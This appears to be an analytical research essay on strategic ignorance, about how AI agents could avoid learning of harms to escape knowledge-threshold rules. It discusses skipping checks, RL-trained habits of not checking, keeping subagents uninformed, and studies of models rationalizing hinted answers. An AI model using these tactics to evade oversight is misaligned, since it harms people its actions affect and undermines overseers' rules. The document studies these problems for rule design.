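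A common shortcut is the *myopic policy*, which values each computation as though the agent will run at most one more before acting. Hay and colleagues note that it tends to stop too early, because it often takes several results to change a choice. The shortcut is good enough for deciding to skip a full check, since the value of −3 came from looking one step ahead. Selective inquiry through small tests requires looking further ahead. In the earlier example, a single test moves the agent's credence from 0.67 to either 0.5 or 0.8, and the agent must refrain at both values. A myopic policy therefore assigns no value to the test, even though a series of such tests would often let the agent act.

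Explicit calculation helps an investigator because the program contains a number for the value of the check. Someone who can read the program's internal state could find that this number was negative even before accounting for the computation the check would require.

### Habits from training

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* credits Russell and Wefald with a method for working out parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a program can estimate a computation's effects quickly without doing all this arithmetic each time. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents an algorithm that lets a program learn which computations to run, since choosing them optimally is intractable. A program that has learned this can skip a check without estimating what it would lose by running the check.

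Suppose we train a program on the running example with *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to higher reward. At first the program checks at random in half of its attempts. Attempts with a check earn 7 on average and attempts without one earn 10, so the overall average is 8.5. Because checking earns less than average, training makes it rarer, until the program acts without checking. The program never had to multiply a credence by a benefit, because training averaged the rewards over thousands of attempts. The objection that an agent must know what it is avoiding has little force here, since the program need not represent the harmful possibility when it skips the check.

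Some indirect evidence suggests that training can shape reasoning in this way. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning and then told them to follow written principles that conflicted with what training had rewarded. As judged by another language model, motivated reasoning, in which the wanted conclusion shapes the argument, increased steadily during training. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) could predict this behaviour about as well as a language model that read the full reasoning afterwards.

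In both experiments, the models were justifying answers that earlier training or a planted hint had steered them toward. This makes it plausible that something other than the written argument can determine its conclusion, but neither experiment shows a model skipping a check because the result might be unwelcome.

Habits also complicate the test for strategic ignorance described earlier, in which an experimenter removes the penalty and sees whether the agent now checks the consequences. A calculating agent would change its behaviour at once. A trained program might keep skipping the check out of habit, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the penalty had not caused the behaviour. A fairer test would be to train a second copy without the penalty and compare the two. If operators impose the rule only after training, the program has had no chance to learn the habit.

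### Knowledge divided among helpers

Isaac Asimov described the remaining route in his 1957 detective novel *The Naked Sun*. The robots in his stories obey built-in laws, the first of which begins "A robot may not injure a human being". According to the novel's page on Fandom, a fan encyclopedia, the detective Elijah Baley travels to the planet Solaria to investigate a murder. During the case, he argues that people have been misstating the First Law. A robot can only refrain from what it recognises as harmful, so the law really forbids it to do anything that, "to its knowledge", will harm a human being.

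Those added words allow a robot to be used as a murder weapon. Somebody could order it to put a substance in a person's food without telling it that the substance is poison. A murderer could also divide the job among several robots, so that each performs a step that looks harmless and none can foresee the result. Baley also worries that in a war, a robot-controlled spaceship with no crew might assume that other ships have none either, and destroy them without breaking the law.

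A human deliberately keeps Asimov's robots from understanding what they are doing, because they would presumably refuse if they understood. An artificial agent that assigns work to other programs could do the same. Suppose a planning program has a credence of 0.9 that an act is harmful, while the program that carries it out has been told little and has a credence of 0.3. If the threshold rule depends only on the second program's credence, the act goes ahead. By the planner's estimate, a full check would have allowed the act only one time in ten, so keeping the second program uninformed gains the planner 9. This is well above the ceiling of 5, which holds only if the rule takes account of all the information the system has.

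Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's stories as a thought experiment in designing rules for machines and finds that no wording, even an outright ban on harm, spares the robot from having to judge. Sometimes every option, including inaction, puts a person at some risk, so a useful robot has to estimate how likely and how serious each harm is. It must also decide whether to act at once or gather more data, which might reveal somebody in greater danger. Clarke suggests handling that choice with the economics of information, and warns of "paralysis by analysis". A robot that had to rule out every possible harm could never act. Any workable law must therefore let the robot stop inquiring at some point, and as long as the robot chooses that point, it has some room to choose a convenient one.

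### Whether greater capability helps

A more capable agent might be better at choosing what not to compute. It could predict more accurately which computations would lower its payoff, and it could plan a series of small tests where a myopic controller would predict no gain. It could also have more computations to choose from and more helpers to share the work.

Greater capability also reduces the time and compute that a check takes. Avoidance should then be easier to detect, because an agent can less plausibly say that a check would have taken too long. The incentive to avoid checking stays the same, because the value of −3 was calculated assuming that the check took no time or compute.

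Better judgement is a more serious obstacle for an avoiding agent. Suppose 30% of acts of a certain kind are harmful. A weak agent can't tell which, so its credence that an act is harmful is 0.3 each time, and it gains 3 by not checking. A stronger agent notices clues during its ordinary work, so its credence is 0.1 for three quarters of the acts and 0.9 for the rest. In the first group, it gains only 1 by skipping a full check. In the second, the rule already forbids the act, and selective inquiry can beat a full check by at most 1. The average gain falls from 3 to about 1, and the share of cases that end in harm falls from 30% to about 10%.

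This only works if the stronger agent can't avoid noticing the clues. Suppose the reservoir program's flood simulation also showed when to release water for the best price. If that information was worth more than the 8 the program expects to lose by simulating, it would run the simulation and learn about floods as a by-product. A more capable program might write a narrower simulation that covered the turbines and left out the fields. Capability therefore reduces the problem when a system can't do its job well without learning about the harm, but may make it worse when the system can.

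A coding assistant that has to understand a program to change it will often come across the program's security flaws, but a trading system has no comparable reason to find out who is on the losing side of its trades. It is hard to say which situation is more common. Experiments on language models don't yet settle the question, although Tafveez reads one set of results as weakening the case for strategic ignorance.

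### Barring the thought instead of the outcome

One response would be to train a system never to think along the lines of "this check might stop me, so I'll skip it". The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2023 that measures of this kind are less secure than they look. He was writing about deception, but his argument also applies here. If deceiving people would help a system reach its goals, training the system to avoid the thought doesn't change that. A capable system needs general skills for its legitimate work, such as restating a problem in other terms or breaking it into parts. Some new combination of those skills may lead to the same outcome without any step that resembles the barred thought. Soares called his illustrative story fanciful and didn't claim that real systems would fail in that particular way.

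The threshold rule fits this pattern closely. Forbidding the thought does not change the difference between 10 and 7, and the program with the trained habit skipped the check without producing the thought.

One critic replied that deception is a relation between a system and the people it deals with, and that a system can recognise it as a bad consequence. The system could then use its ordinary planning ability to avoid deception, as it does with other bad results, and greater skill would make it better at this. Another reader made the related point that a system averse both to deception and to looking for ways around that aversion would not spend effort on finding them, and would be unlikely to hit on one by accident.

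These replies are strongest for a system that already has such an aversion, while Soares's worry is largely about how to instil it reliably. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because one of Soares's own two solutions was to build a system for which deception really would not serve its goals. That system could freely consider whether deception would help and conclude that it wouldn't. The equivalent for the reservoir program would be an objective that counted the damage to the fields. The flood simulation would then be worth running, and nobody would need to monitor the program's reasons for skipping it.

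## What counts as knowing for an agent that computes

So far, the reservoir program's rule has tested the program's credence in a flood when it acts, so the program could stay under the 0.95 threshold by not running the simulation. The operators could have used a different test. Suppose the fast release would flood the fields tonight, and this follows from data the program already has. Whether the program knows about the flood depends on what the rule counts as knowledge.

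| Test | What counts as known | Does the program know about the flood if it skips the simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit belief | Conclusions the agent has drawn | No |
| Implicit knowledge | Everything that follows from the agent's data | Yes |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Whatever the agent's own procedure would confirm | Yes, if the simulation is part of that procedure |
| Accessible knowledge | Whatever a cheap and reliable check would have shown | Yes, if the simulation is quick and accurate enough |

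### Explicit belief

The simplest model of explicit belief is a list of sentences that the agent accepts. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, also describe a version by Kurt Konolige, in which the list contains whatever the agent can derive from its starting facts using a fixed set of inference rules. A stricter version adds a sentence only when the agent has actually derived it.

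Under the strict version, an agent can avoid knowing something by stopping one step before the conclusion. The program might calculate that the river will reach 4.2 metres at the bridge, and have a stored note that the fields flood above 4 metres, but never combine the two to conclude that the fields will flood. An inspector would find it absurd to say the program didn't know, but the test treats a conclusion one step away the same as one that would take a year to reach. Its advantage is that it never penalizes an agent for something the agent had no way of working out.

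### Implicit knowledge

An agent has *implicit knowledge* of a claim if the claim is true in every situation compatible with its information. If the data rule out every situation in which the fields stay dry, the program implicitly knows that they will flood, whether or not it has computed anything.

No real agent can know everything that this definition attributes to it. Under this definition, every agent knows all logical truths and all the consequences of what it knows, which logicians call the problem of *logical omniscience*. For example, anyone who understands arithmetic would know whether 2^24,036,583 − 1, a number with more than seven million digits, is prime. A spy who couldn't factor large numbers would still know their factors. The definition is still useful for analysing a system from outside, when nobody supposes that its parts compute what they know. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*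 describes such knowledge as "ideal" and suited to specifications.

A rule based on implicit knowledge would remove the gain from not computing. If the program skipped the simulation and released the water tonight, it would break the rule, just as if the operators had forbidden floods outright. To be sure of complying, it would have to simulate or use the slow release, and simulating earns more (92 against 60). But if predicting the flood took a year of computing, the program could comply only by always using the slow release. The program could also still avoid observing things, for example by disconnecting the river gauge, because implicit knowledge depends on the agent's data.

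Standard probability theory has the same problem with omniscience. A claim that is true in every possible situation gets probability 1, so if the data settle that the fields will flood, the theory rules out a credence of 0.2. Halpern and Pucella allow such credences by using *impossible worlds*. In their example, Alice doesn't know whether some number n is prime. If n is prime, no possible world makes it composite, but Alice hasn't worked this out, so the model includes a world where n is composite among those she considers. As she computes more, she can recognise some worlds as impossible and discard them.

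This allows the program's credence of 0.2, but it removes most of the usual guarantees about probability. Halpern and Pucella show that two logically equivalent claims can then have different probabilities, and that the probabilities of a claim and its negation need not add to 1. The result of a threshold rule could therefore depend on how a claim is worded. The program might have a credence of 0.97 that the river will pass 4 metres at the bridge and 0.2 that the fields will flood, even if each implies the other.

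### Algorithmic knowledge

A compromise is to count what an agent's own procedure would tell it. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, represent an agent's internal state as an algorithm A together with some data ℓ. Given a claim φ and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows φ exactly when

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

A "No" means the agent doesn't know φ, which is different from knowing that φ is false. A "?" means it can't work out whether it knows φ.

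The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" will be right, and anyone can run both, but that doesn't help someone who can't tell which to trust. Including the algorithm also allows an expert and a novice at blackjack to see the same cards but know different things, because they use different methods to work out what the cards imply.

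This definition depends on what the algorithm would return if the agent ran it. If the flood simulation is part of the algorithm, the program counts as knowing about the flood even if it never runs the simulation, so it gains nothing by skipping the computation. But if the algorithm also includes the metalevel controller that selects what to run, and the controller doesn't run the simulation, a query about floods returns "?". Halpern and colleagues say that the line between algorithm and data depends on the application. Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide how much of the program belongs to the algorithm.

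An algorithm is *sound* if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. One that always returns "?" is sound, because it never gives a wrong answer. An agent that can choose its own algorithm might therefore pick one that returns "?" to every inconvenient question, and an audit that checks only for errors would pass it. The rule could also require the algorithm to be *complete*, meaning it always returns "Yes" or "No". That is too demanding in general, but Halpern and colleagues define a limited form of completeness that covers only chosen claims and data, so an operator could require it for floods alone.

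The rule would also need a time limit. Halpern and colleagues assume that the algorithm finishes within one round, a unit of activity whose length the modeller chooses. The result of a ten-minute simulation would count as known if a round lasted an hour, but not if it lasted a second.

Many useful algorithms sometimes make mistakes. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, argue that a "Yes" from such an algorithm is evidence for a claim, and that the claim's probability also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Suppose the program has a quick flood test that is right 90% of the time, on both wet and dry nights. If its credence in a flood starts at 0.2, a warning raises that credence to only about 0.69. The program could then release the water without breaking a rule that applies only at a credence of 0.95 or higher. A rule that counted every warning as knowledge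 would prevent that release, but about three in ten warnings would be false alarms.

### Accessible knowledge

A rule can also count what a reasonable check would have shown, even if the agent has never run one. In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Elija Perrier defines a score for this in companies. A *pipeline* is a series of steps that could establish a claim, such as searching the files, having a language model summarize the results, and verifying the summary. Its score is

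s = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε).

Here T measures the resources the pipeline is expected to use, usually time, τ is a reference time chosen for the context, and ε is the total chance of error. If errors at different steps are independent, 1 − ε is the product of the steps' chances of being correct. The firm's score for a claim is the highest score of any pipeline available to it. The firm counts as knowing the claim if that score reaches a threshold θ, which depends on the legal standard and the stakes.

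Perrier tried this on two imaginary firms with the same 62 documents. Some of the documents described misconduct in euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One firm had a keyword search, and the other had a search based on similarity of meaning, with a language model to check the results. On a question about bias in hiring, the search by meaning took a simulated 2.09 seconds and made no errors. A reference time of 10 seconds reproduces the published score:

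s = 1 / (1 + 2.09/10) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.83.

This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the firm counts as knowing about the bias even if nobody runs the search. The keyword search missed the relevant documents, so its error was 1 and its score was 0. The check's speed and accuracy both matter. If the language model gave wrong answers more than about 15% of the time, the better-equipped firm would fall below the threshold too.

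The score measures whether a firm could find something out, but not what it would find, so it would be just as high if the hiring process were fair. A rule based on the score would also have to account for what the check would have revealed.

A bigger problem is that slow searches score so low even when they succeed. On a different question, the keyword search took 5.9 seconds and found everything it needed without error, but scored only 0.63. By the formula, the firm doesn't know a fact it has looked up correctly. Perrier's separate definition of actual knowledge, for pipelines that a firm has run, also requires a high score, so it has the same problem.

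This gives a firm a way to avoid knowing things. Even a perfectly accurate search falls below 0.7 once it takes more than about 4.3 seconds, so the better-equipped firm could avoid knowing by adding a delay of two and a half seconds. A firm with a slow search could also let its files accumulate. In Perrier's simulation, the keyword search took 6 seconds with 60 documents and more than 100 seconds with 1,000.

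Perrier would treat some of these tricks as willful blindness. This means that the firm is aware that the fact in question is highly probable, but chooses not to run a pipeline that scores close to 1 or arranges its systems so that the pipeline never runs.

These conditions draw on American court decisions. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm that certain patterns of transactions suggest sanctions evasion. Staff could search for them in seconds, but a manager tells them not to run any new screens until the next scheduled audit. Perrier says the search scores well because it takes little computation "and/or" makes few errors, but his formula requires both for a high score. An instant search that is wrong 80% of the time scores only 0.2. To catch a firm that slowed its search on purpose, a court would also have to score the search as it ran before the firm slowed it.

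The reservoir program isn't willfully blind, because that requires believing a flood highly probable, and its credence is only 0.2. It could still have constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge attributed to someone who could and should have found out. For that, Perrier requires only that a good enough pipeline was available, and he counts some pipelines that were never built. One of his examples is a bank that had the data and staff to build a better detector of money laundering but didn't. This is a reasonable demand on a bank, but a capable coding agent could write code to check for almost anything, so the rule's fairness would depend mostly on the cost limit.

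### Never considering the question

An agent may be to blame for its own ignorance. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) starts from the philosopher Rik Peels's account of how someone can be ignorant of a truth. In *disbelieving ignorance*, the person believes the claim is false. In *suspending ignorance*, they have considered it but not made up their mind. In *deep ignorance*, they have never considered it. Peels also includes people who believe a truth without knowing it. Peels argues that disbelieving and deep ignorance can excuse a person completely, while suspending ignorance excuses them only in part.

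In Peels's example, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. He has no reason to suspect this, so he isn't to blame. In a second version, he has heard on the news that somebody is poisoning chocolate in his neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. He gives it to her anyway because his family often leaves opened bars around. Peels thinks he is acting recklessly, though he is less to blame than if he had known about the poison.

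The agents in the earlier examples are like the father who has heard the news. The reservoir program estimates a one-in-five chance of a flood and releases the water anyway. Under its threshold rule this is a complete excuse, but Peels would call it a partial one.

Kubyshkina and colleagues define an operator I for ignorance that excuses completely. Iφ is true in a world w if φ is true in w but not in any other world that the agent considers in w. Ordinary possible worlds can't distinguish disbelieving a claim from never considering it, because every claim is either true or false in each of them. The logic therefore allows incomplete worlds, in which a claim can be neither. The father disbelieves "the chocolate might be poisoned" if it is false in every world he considers, and he has never thought about it if it is neither true nor false in all of them.

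The logic also models how news can end an excuse. Logicians usually model an announcement by deleting the worlds in which it isn't true. Here, that would delete every world the father was considering, so by the definition he would still be ignorant of what he had just heard. Kubyshkina and colleagues instead add a world that contains the news, its consequences, and the truths he was already taking into account. The news is then true in a world he considers, so he no longer has a full excuse. The news doesn't have to be true, as long as it doesn't contradict the facts.

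If an agent is excused more for never considering a question than for suspecting the answer, it has a reason to avoid the question. This is hard to do deliberately, because a controller that skips a check based on its credence in harm has already considered the harm. But an agent could make a more general choice in advance to model only the turbines and the price of electricity, because wider models tend to turn up restrictions, and so never think about the fields. Training could also produce this habit without the agent choosing it.

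In the logic, whether an agent has an excuse depends only on the worlds it considers now, not on how it came to consider them. A father who turns off the radio whenever the news comes on has the same excuse as one who happened to miss the broadcast. Kubyshkina and colleagues assume that Peels's conditions for an excuse hold in the cases they model, so they don't claim to settle the case of the father who turns off the radio. We could blame him for turning it off if he did it to avoid hearing about dangers. For a program, we would have to find out why it uses the model it does, which is harder than reading off a credence.

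A threshold rule is also hard to apply to a claim the agent has never considered, because the agent has no credence to compare with 0.95. If the software treats a missing number as zero, the program will release the water. Designers need to decide in advance whether a missing credence should block the act or trigger a check.

Deep ignorance is easy to end. Asking the program whether the fields will flood makes it consider the question, even if it can't yet answer. A rule that mentions floods can do the same, as long as the program's planner takes the rule as input. But a rule against "serious harm" leaves the agent to think of the possible harms itself, and the agent would have a full excuse for any it never thought of.

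### Whose knowledge counts

An AI system may consist of a planning model, several subagents, a memory store and outside tools. As in the example of the planner with the uninformed helper, dividing knowledge among these parts can defeat a rule that tests only one of them. Suppose one subagent has tonight's water level and another has the map and the river model. Neither can work out alone that the fields will flood, but their combined information implies it.

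Logicians call what follows from a group's pooled information its *distributed knowledge*. Halpern and Moses (2000), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe communication as changing a system's state of knowledge. Here, one message containing the water level would let the subagent with the map predict the flood. If the rule tests each subagent separately, the system can gain by not sending that message.

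Company law has a similar problem, and Perrier describes two approaches to it. Under the *identification doctrine*, a company knows what its "directing mind" knows, which usually means the people in charge. Under versions of the *collective knowledge doctrine*, a court can add together what different employees know. Applied to an AI system, the identification doctrine would test only what the planner knows, so the planner could benefit from never asking its subagents for reports. The collective doctrine would remove this benefit. But if it also counted everything that followed from the combined information, it would again assume logical omniscience, and adding more subagents would make the problem worse.

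Perrier's score limits this by counting only what the whole system could find out reliably and with little effort. He bases the score on the theory of extended cognition, which holds that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind. By the same reasoning, a memory store would count as part of an AI system if the system could search it quickly. It is less clear whether outside tools count. Perrier includes software that does a firm's thinking under the firm's control, but an agent might get its flood forecasts from a service that somebody else runs.

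Designers also have good reasons to keep some information separate. Perrier considers it a sign of willful blindness to hide relevant documents in a store that company-wide searches skip. But a program that schedules hospital appointments probably shouldn't be able to read every patient's medical records, even if they would sometimes show that an appointment was dangerous. A rule that treated the scheduler as knowing everything in the records would pressure the hospital to give the scheduler access to them. The hospital could instead let the scheduler query the records system about whether a particular appointment is safe and receive only a yes or no.

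## Staying ignorant to influence others or one's later self

Most of the gains from ignorance described so far come from a rule that depends on what the agent knows. Ignorance can also benefit the agent without such a rule, because other people may react to what the agent knows, or the knowledge may later lead the agent to do something that it would now like to prevent.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about bargaining in the 1950s, pointed out that a threat can't work on someone who hasn't received it. Suppose an extortionist is considering sending a shopkeeper a letter that threatens to break her windows unless she pays him $300. Replacing the windows would cost her $1,000, so if she reads the letter and believes it, paying is cheaper. But if he knows that she throws away anonymous letters unopened, he has nothing to gain from sending one, and breaking the windows would only risk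 his arrest. Taneva and Wiseman (2021), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, cite Schelling for the point that a public commitment to avoid information can strengthen a bargaining position.

The commitment has to be public. If the extortionist wrongly believes that the shopkeeper reads her letters, he may take her silence as a refusal and break the windows, leaving her worse off than if she had read the letter and paid.

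### A fact that would tempt a later self

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, applied a similar idea to one person at different times. The person has *time-inconsistent* preferences, meaning that what she now wants for tomorrow differs from what she will want tomorrow. She can consume something that may harm her later, and she can learn about the harm for free. They show that she may still choose to stop learning before she has learned all she can.

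*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) uses a short version of this model, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a smoker decides each day, today and tomorrow, whether to smoke that day. Smoking gives her a pleasure of 1 on the day and, with probability θ, causes a harm of 4 two days later. Because of her *present bias*, she always counts everything in the future at half its value. She thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.65, so her average estimate is 0.55. She could find out the true value by reading a free leaflet.

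If she doesn't read the leaflet, smoking today is worth 1 − ½ × 0.55 × 4 = −0.1 to her, so she abstains. She makes the same calculation tomorrow and abstains again, so her total payoff is 0.

If she reads it and learns that θ is 0.65, she also abstains on both days. If θ is 0.45, smoking today is worth 1 − ½ × 0.45 × 4 = 0.1, so she smokes, and she will smoke tomorrow for the same reason. But from today's point of view, the pleasure of tomorrow's cigarettes is also in the future and counts for only half, so they are worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.45 × 4 = −0.4. Her total is therefore −0.3. Since this happens half the time, reading the leaflet lowers her expected payoff by 0.15.

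The smoker avoids the leaflet because it might reassure her, whereas the reservoir program skipped its simulation because the result might be bad news. If she could commit today to not smoking tomorrow, the leaflet would be worth 0.05 to her, because she could enjoy today's cigarettes if she learned the risk was low, without starting a habit.

We can also see the problem in her payoff curve. With these numbers, smoking on both days is bad for her, as she sees it today, whenever her estimate of θ is above 0.375, but she manages to abstain only when it is above 0.5. At 0.5 her payoff jumps from about −0.5 to 0, so the curve isn't convex and some information will hurt her. Mariotti and colleagues show that without present bias, the jump disappears and the curve becomes convex.

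She is sometimes better off knowing something. Suppose θ could also be 0.1, and all three values are equally likely. Her average estimate is then 0.4, so without information she smokes on both days.

| What she learns | Payoff if θ = 0.1 | Payoff if θ = 0.45 | Payoff if θ = 0.65 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.10 |
| The exact value of θ | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.27 |
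| Only whether θ is 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

The vaguer answer is better because when θ isn't 0.1, it leaves her with an average estimate of 0.55, which is high enough to make her abstain. Mariotti and colleagues prove that the best information for such a person always tells her only whether the risk is above or below some cutoff.

The two-day example leaves out the fact that she will want to read the leaflet tomorrow if it is still available, because she will then have no later day of smoking to worry about. But a person with many days ahead always has later selves to restrain. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, each successive self can choose to stop learning once it holds certain beliefs, and every equilibrium in which this happens is better for all of those selves than one in which they learn everything.

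Present bias can also lead people to stay ignorant so that they can indulge, rather than to stop themselves from indulging, as the smoker does. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which this seems to have happened. Of the participants, 58% ignored free information about calories, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. The paper's model explains this by a wish to avoid guilt.

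### Employers, suppliers and partners

An employer can use ignorance to keep a threat believable, as the economist Jacques Crémer argued in 1995. Suppose a shop owner threatens to dismiss her manager after a year of poor sales. He values keeping the job at 10 and the effort of working hard at −2. He is talented, so sales are good with probability 0.9 if he works hard and 0.5 if he doesn't. If the owner will carry out the threat, his expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 if he works hard and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if he doesn't, so he works hard.

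Suppose that after a poor year she can find out whether he has talent. She will want to keep a talented manager, because a replacement would probably be worse. If he expects this, he slacks, because he gets 10 by slacking and 8 by working hard. When she can't find out, poor sales suggest a poor manager, and dismissing him is in her own interest. She will sometimes lose a good manager this way, but the threat of dismissal gets him to work hard.

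A supplier can gain if a buyer thinks the supplier may not know its own costs. Taneva and Wiseman list Kessler's 1998 work on procurement costs among the studies that found a benefit in ignorance. In a simple example, a job costs the supplier either 2 or 8, with equal probability. The buyer values the job at 12 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the supplier accepts if it expects to at least break even.

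If the supplier is certain to know its cost, the buyer's best offer is 2. Only a low-cost supplier accepts, and it makes no profit. If the supplier is certain not to know, the buyer offers the average cost of 5, and the supplier again makes no profit on average. If the supplier has a 50% chance of knowing, the buyer's best offer is still 5, but a supplier that knows its cost is 2 then earns 3. This happens a quarter of the time, so the supplier's average profit is 0.75, compared with zero in the other two cases.

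Ignorance can also make someone a more reliable partner. Trimmer and colleagues summarize two models of this from Hilbe and Schmid's work on how deliberate ignorance could evolve. One is the *envelope game*, in which a player can learn how much she would give up by cooperating, and a second player can see whether she has looked. Suppose a courier earns 4 for each delivery. The trip costs her 1 in clear weather and 10 in a storm, and 80% of days are clear. The customer gains 2 from a delivery but loses 10 if he relies on her and the parcel doesn't arrive.

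If the courier checks the forecast, she will deliver only on clear days. Relying on her is then worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 to the customer, so he doesn't hire her. If she has no forecast, a trip costs her 2.8 on average, so she always sets out and earns 1.2 on average, and the customer can rely on her.

This may change if the players can talk. A courier who checked the forecast and told the customer about storms before he hired her would earn 2.4 on average. According to Trimmer and colleagues, communication removes the advantage of ignorance in some versions of the game but not all. They also say biological examples are hard to think of.

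Hilbe and Schmid's other model adds players who usually face high costs. On a coast where only 30% of days are clear, a trip costs 7.3 on average, so a courier who set out without a forecast would lose an average of 3.3 per trip. A customer who sees a courier working without forecasts can therefore infer that the courier works somewhere calm. For some payoffs, this model has an equilibrium in which players with usually low costs stay ignorant and the others check their costs, so ignorance signals trustworthiness.

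### Others must be able to tell

The courier would do even better if she could check the forecast in secret. The customer would hire her, she would stay at home on stormy days, and she would earn 2.4 instead of 1.2. A customer who suspected this wouldn't hire her. So her ignorance helps her only if he can verify it.

Taneva and Wiseman build this condition into their model, in which players publicly choose whether to look at information that someone else has designed for them. In their example, a government agency wants to buy internet service. It needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely, and it can publish a report from which bidders could work out which one. A small company can invest in either solution or in neither. A large company doesn't find it profitable to invest in a special solution, and chooses only between a high bid and a low one. The small company's payoffs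 are:

| Small company's choice | If the large company bids high | If the large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in the right solution | 3 | 1 |
| Don't invest | 2 | 0 |
| Invest without knowing which is right (average) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

If both companies read the report, the small one does best to invest in the right solution whatever the large one bids. The large company responds with a low bid, and the small company gets 1. If the small company publicly refuses to read the report, it does best not to invest. The large company can then safely bid high, and the small company gets 2. The small company therefore refuses, and the agency gets neither the low bids nor the right solution it wanted from the report.

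Suppose the small company only claimed not to have read the report. If the large company believed this and bid high, the small one could use the report and get 3. The large company would expect that and ignore the claim. Taneva and Wiseman therefore assume that other players can see the choice not to look and that nobody can reverse it. Without this assumption, looking is never worse than not looking. The small company could meet the condition by submitting its bid before the agency releases the report.

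Being able to refuse information doesn't always help people. Taneva and Wiseman show that whoever designs the information may have to change it so that people are willing to look, and that in some cases every player ends up worse off than if everyone had been required to look.

An agent can influence other people by staying ignorant only if they can see or infer that it doesn't know and won't find out before it acts. The reservoir program didn't need anyone to recognize its ignorance, because its rule took the program's credence directly as input. The smoker doesn't have to convince anyone else either. Her later self will remember whether she read the leaflet, but could still read it.

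### Proving that a computation never ran

An agent can often prove that it hasn't observed something. The date on the small company's bid shows that the bid came before the report, and an intact seal shows that nobody has opened an envelope. But an agent usually can't prove that it hasn't worked something out. Suppose the agency had published all its records years ago, and a bidder could work out the right solution from them in an hour. A bidder who claimed not to have done this couldn't prove it, and could still work out the solution after making the claim.

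Other people can sometimes infer that an agent doesn't know a result because the result would be too hard to compute. If an analysis would take a year on the best available computers and bids are due in a week, everyone can be confident that no bidder has finished it. As agents become more capable, fewer computations are that hard, so this kind of ignorance becomes less believable.

A program can prove its ignorance in some ways that a person can't. It could publish its code so that others could check that it would bid without running the analysis. They would also need evidence that this was the code that would run, and that no other copy had done the analysis and passed on the result. The program could instead leave the bid to a simpler program that couldn't do the analysis, but rivals might suspect that it had worked out the answer first and chosen the simpler program accordingly. Making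 a binding bid before anyone could have finished the analysis avoids both problems, but the program then loses the chance to learn anything else useful before bidding.

Staying ignorant to restrain a later self is also harder when the person could compute the missing fact. The smoker can throw away an unread leaflet, but if she could work out the risk from things she already remembers, she could do so on any later day.

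### Commitment races

Some of these difficulties occur together when agents can predict each other's choices by reasoning. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, they crash and each loses 10.

If Ann works out that Bob has committed to going straight, her best response is to swerve. If Bob can predict this, he has a motive to make the commitment. If Ann couldn't work out his choice, his commitment would not affect her, and if Bob knew this, he would lose that motive. Ann can also commit to going straight herself, before she thinks about Bob at all.

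Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents can end up racing to make such commitments as early as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. If Ann and Bob each commit before considering what the other has done, they crash. The argument is about what Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent is worth threatening because it swerves for Bob even if he created the danger on purpose.

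The main objection is that a sufficiently capable agent could avoid the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent can easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now claims only that, if both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly, its solution could keep the conflict from growing into a disaster. The original advice protects Ann from Bob's commitment, but she can still make a commitment that conflicts with his, which is how they crash.

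Intelligence alone may not be enough either. An agent could be very good at solving problems by itself and still handle these races badly, and it might make a harmful commitment before it understands them. One suggested remedy is for agents to reward openness rather than avoid knowledge. Ann could commit to cooperating with any driver whose decision procedure visibly does its part in a fair outcome. Bob would then benefit from making his procedure easy to read, and Ann would have a reason to read it.

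### Updateless decision theory

*Updateless decision theory* offers a way to get the benefit of ignorance without being ignorant. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best by its starting credences and then follows it, whatever it learns later. The policy can include responses to new facts, but only ones that looked good from the start. Ann could therefore work out that Bob was going straight and still not swerve. Bob would need to know how she makes decisions, which he might be able to learn from her code, rather than have proof that she hadn't thought about him.

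Suppose other drivers can read Ann's policy, and she starts with a credence of 0.95 that the next driver will adapt to it and 0.05 that he will go straight regardless. If her policy is to swerve for anyone committed to going straight, every driver who adapts will commit, and she will always lose 1. If her policy is instead to go straight whatever she learns, her expected payoff is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so an updateless Ann chooses to go straight.

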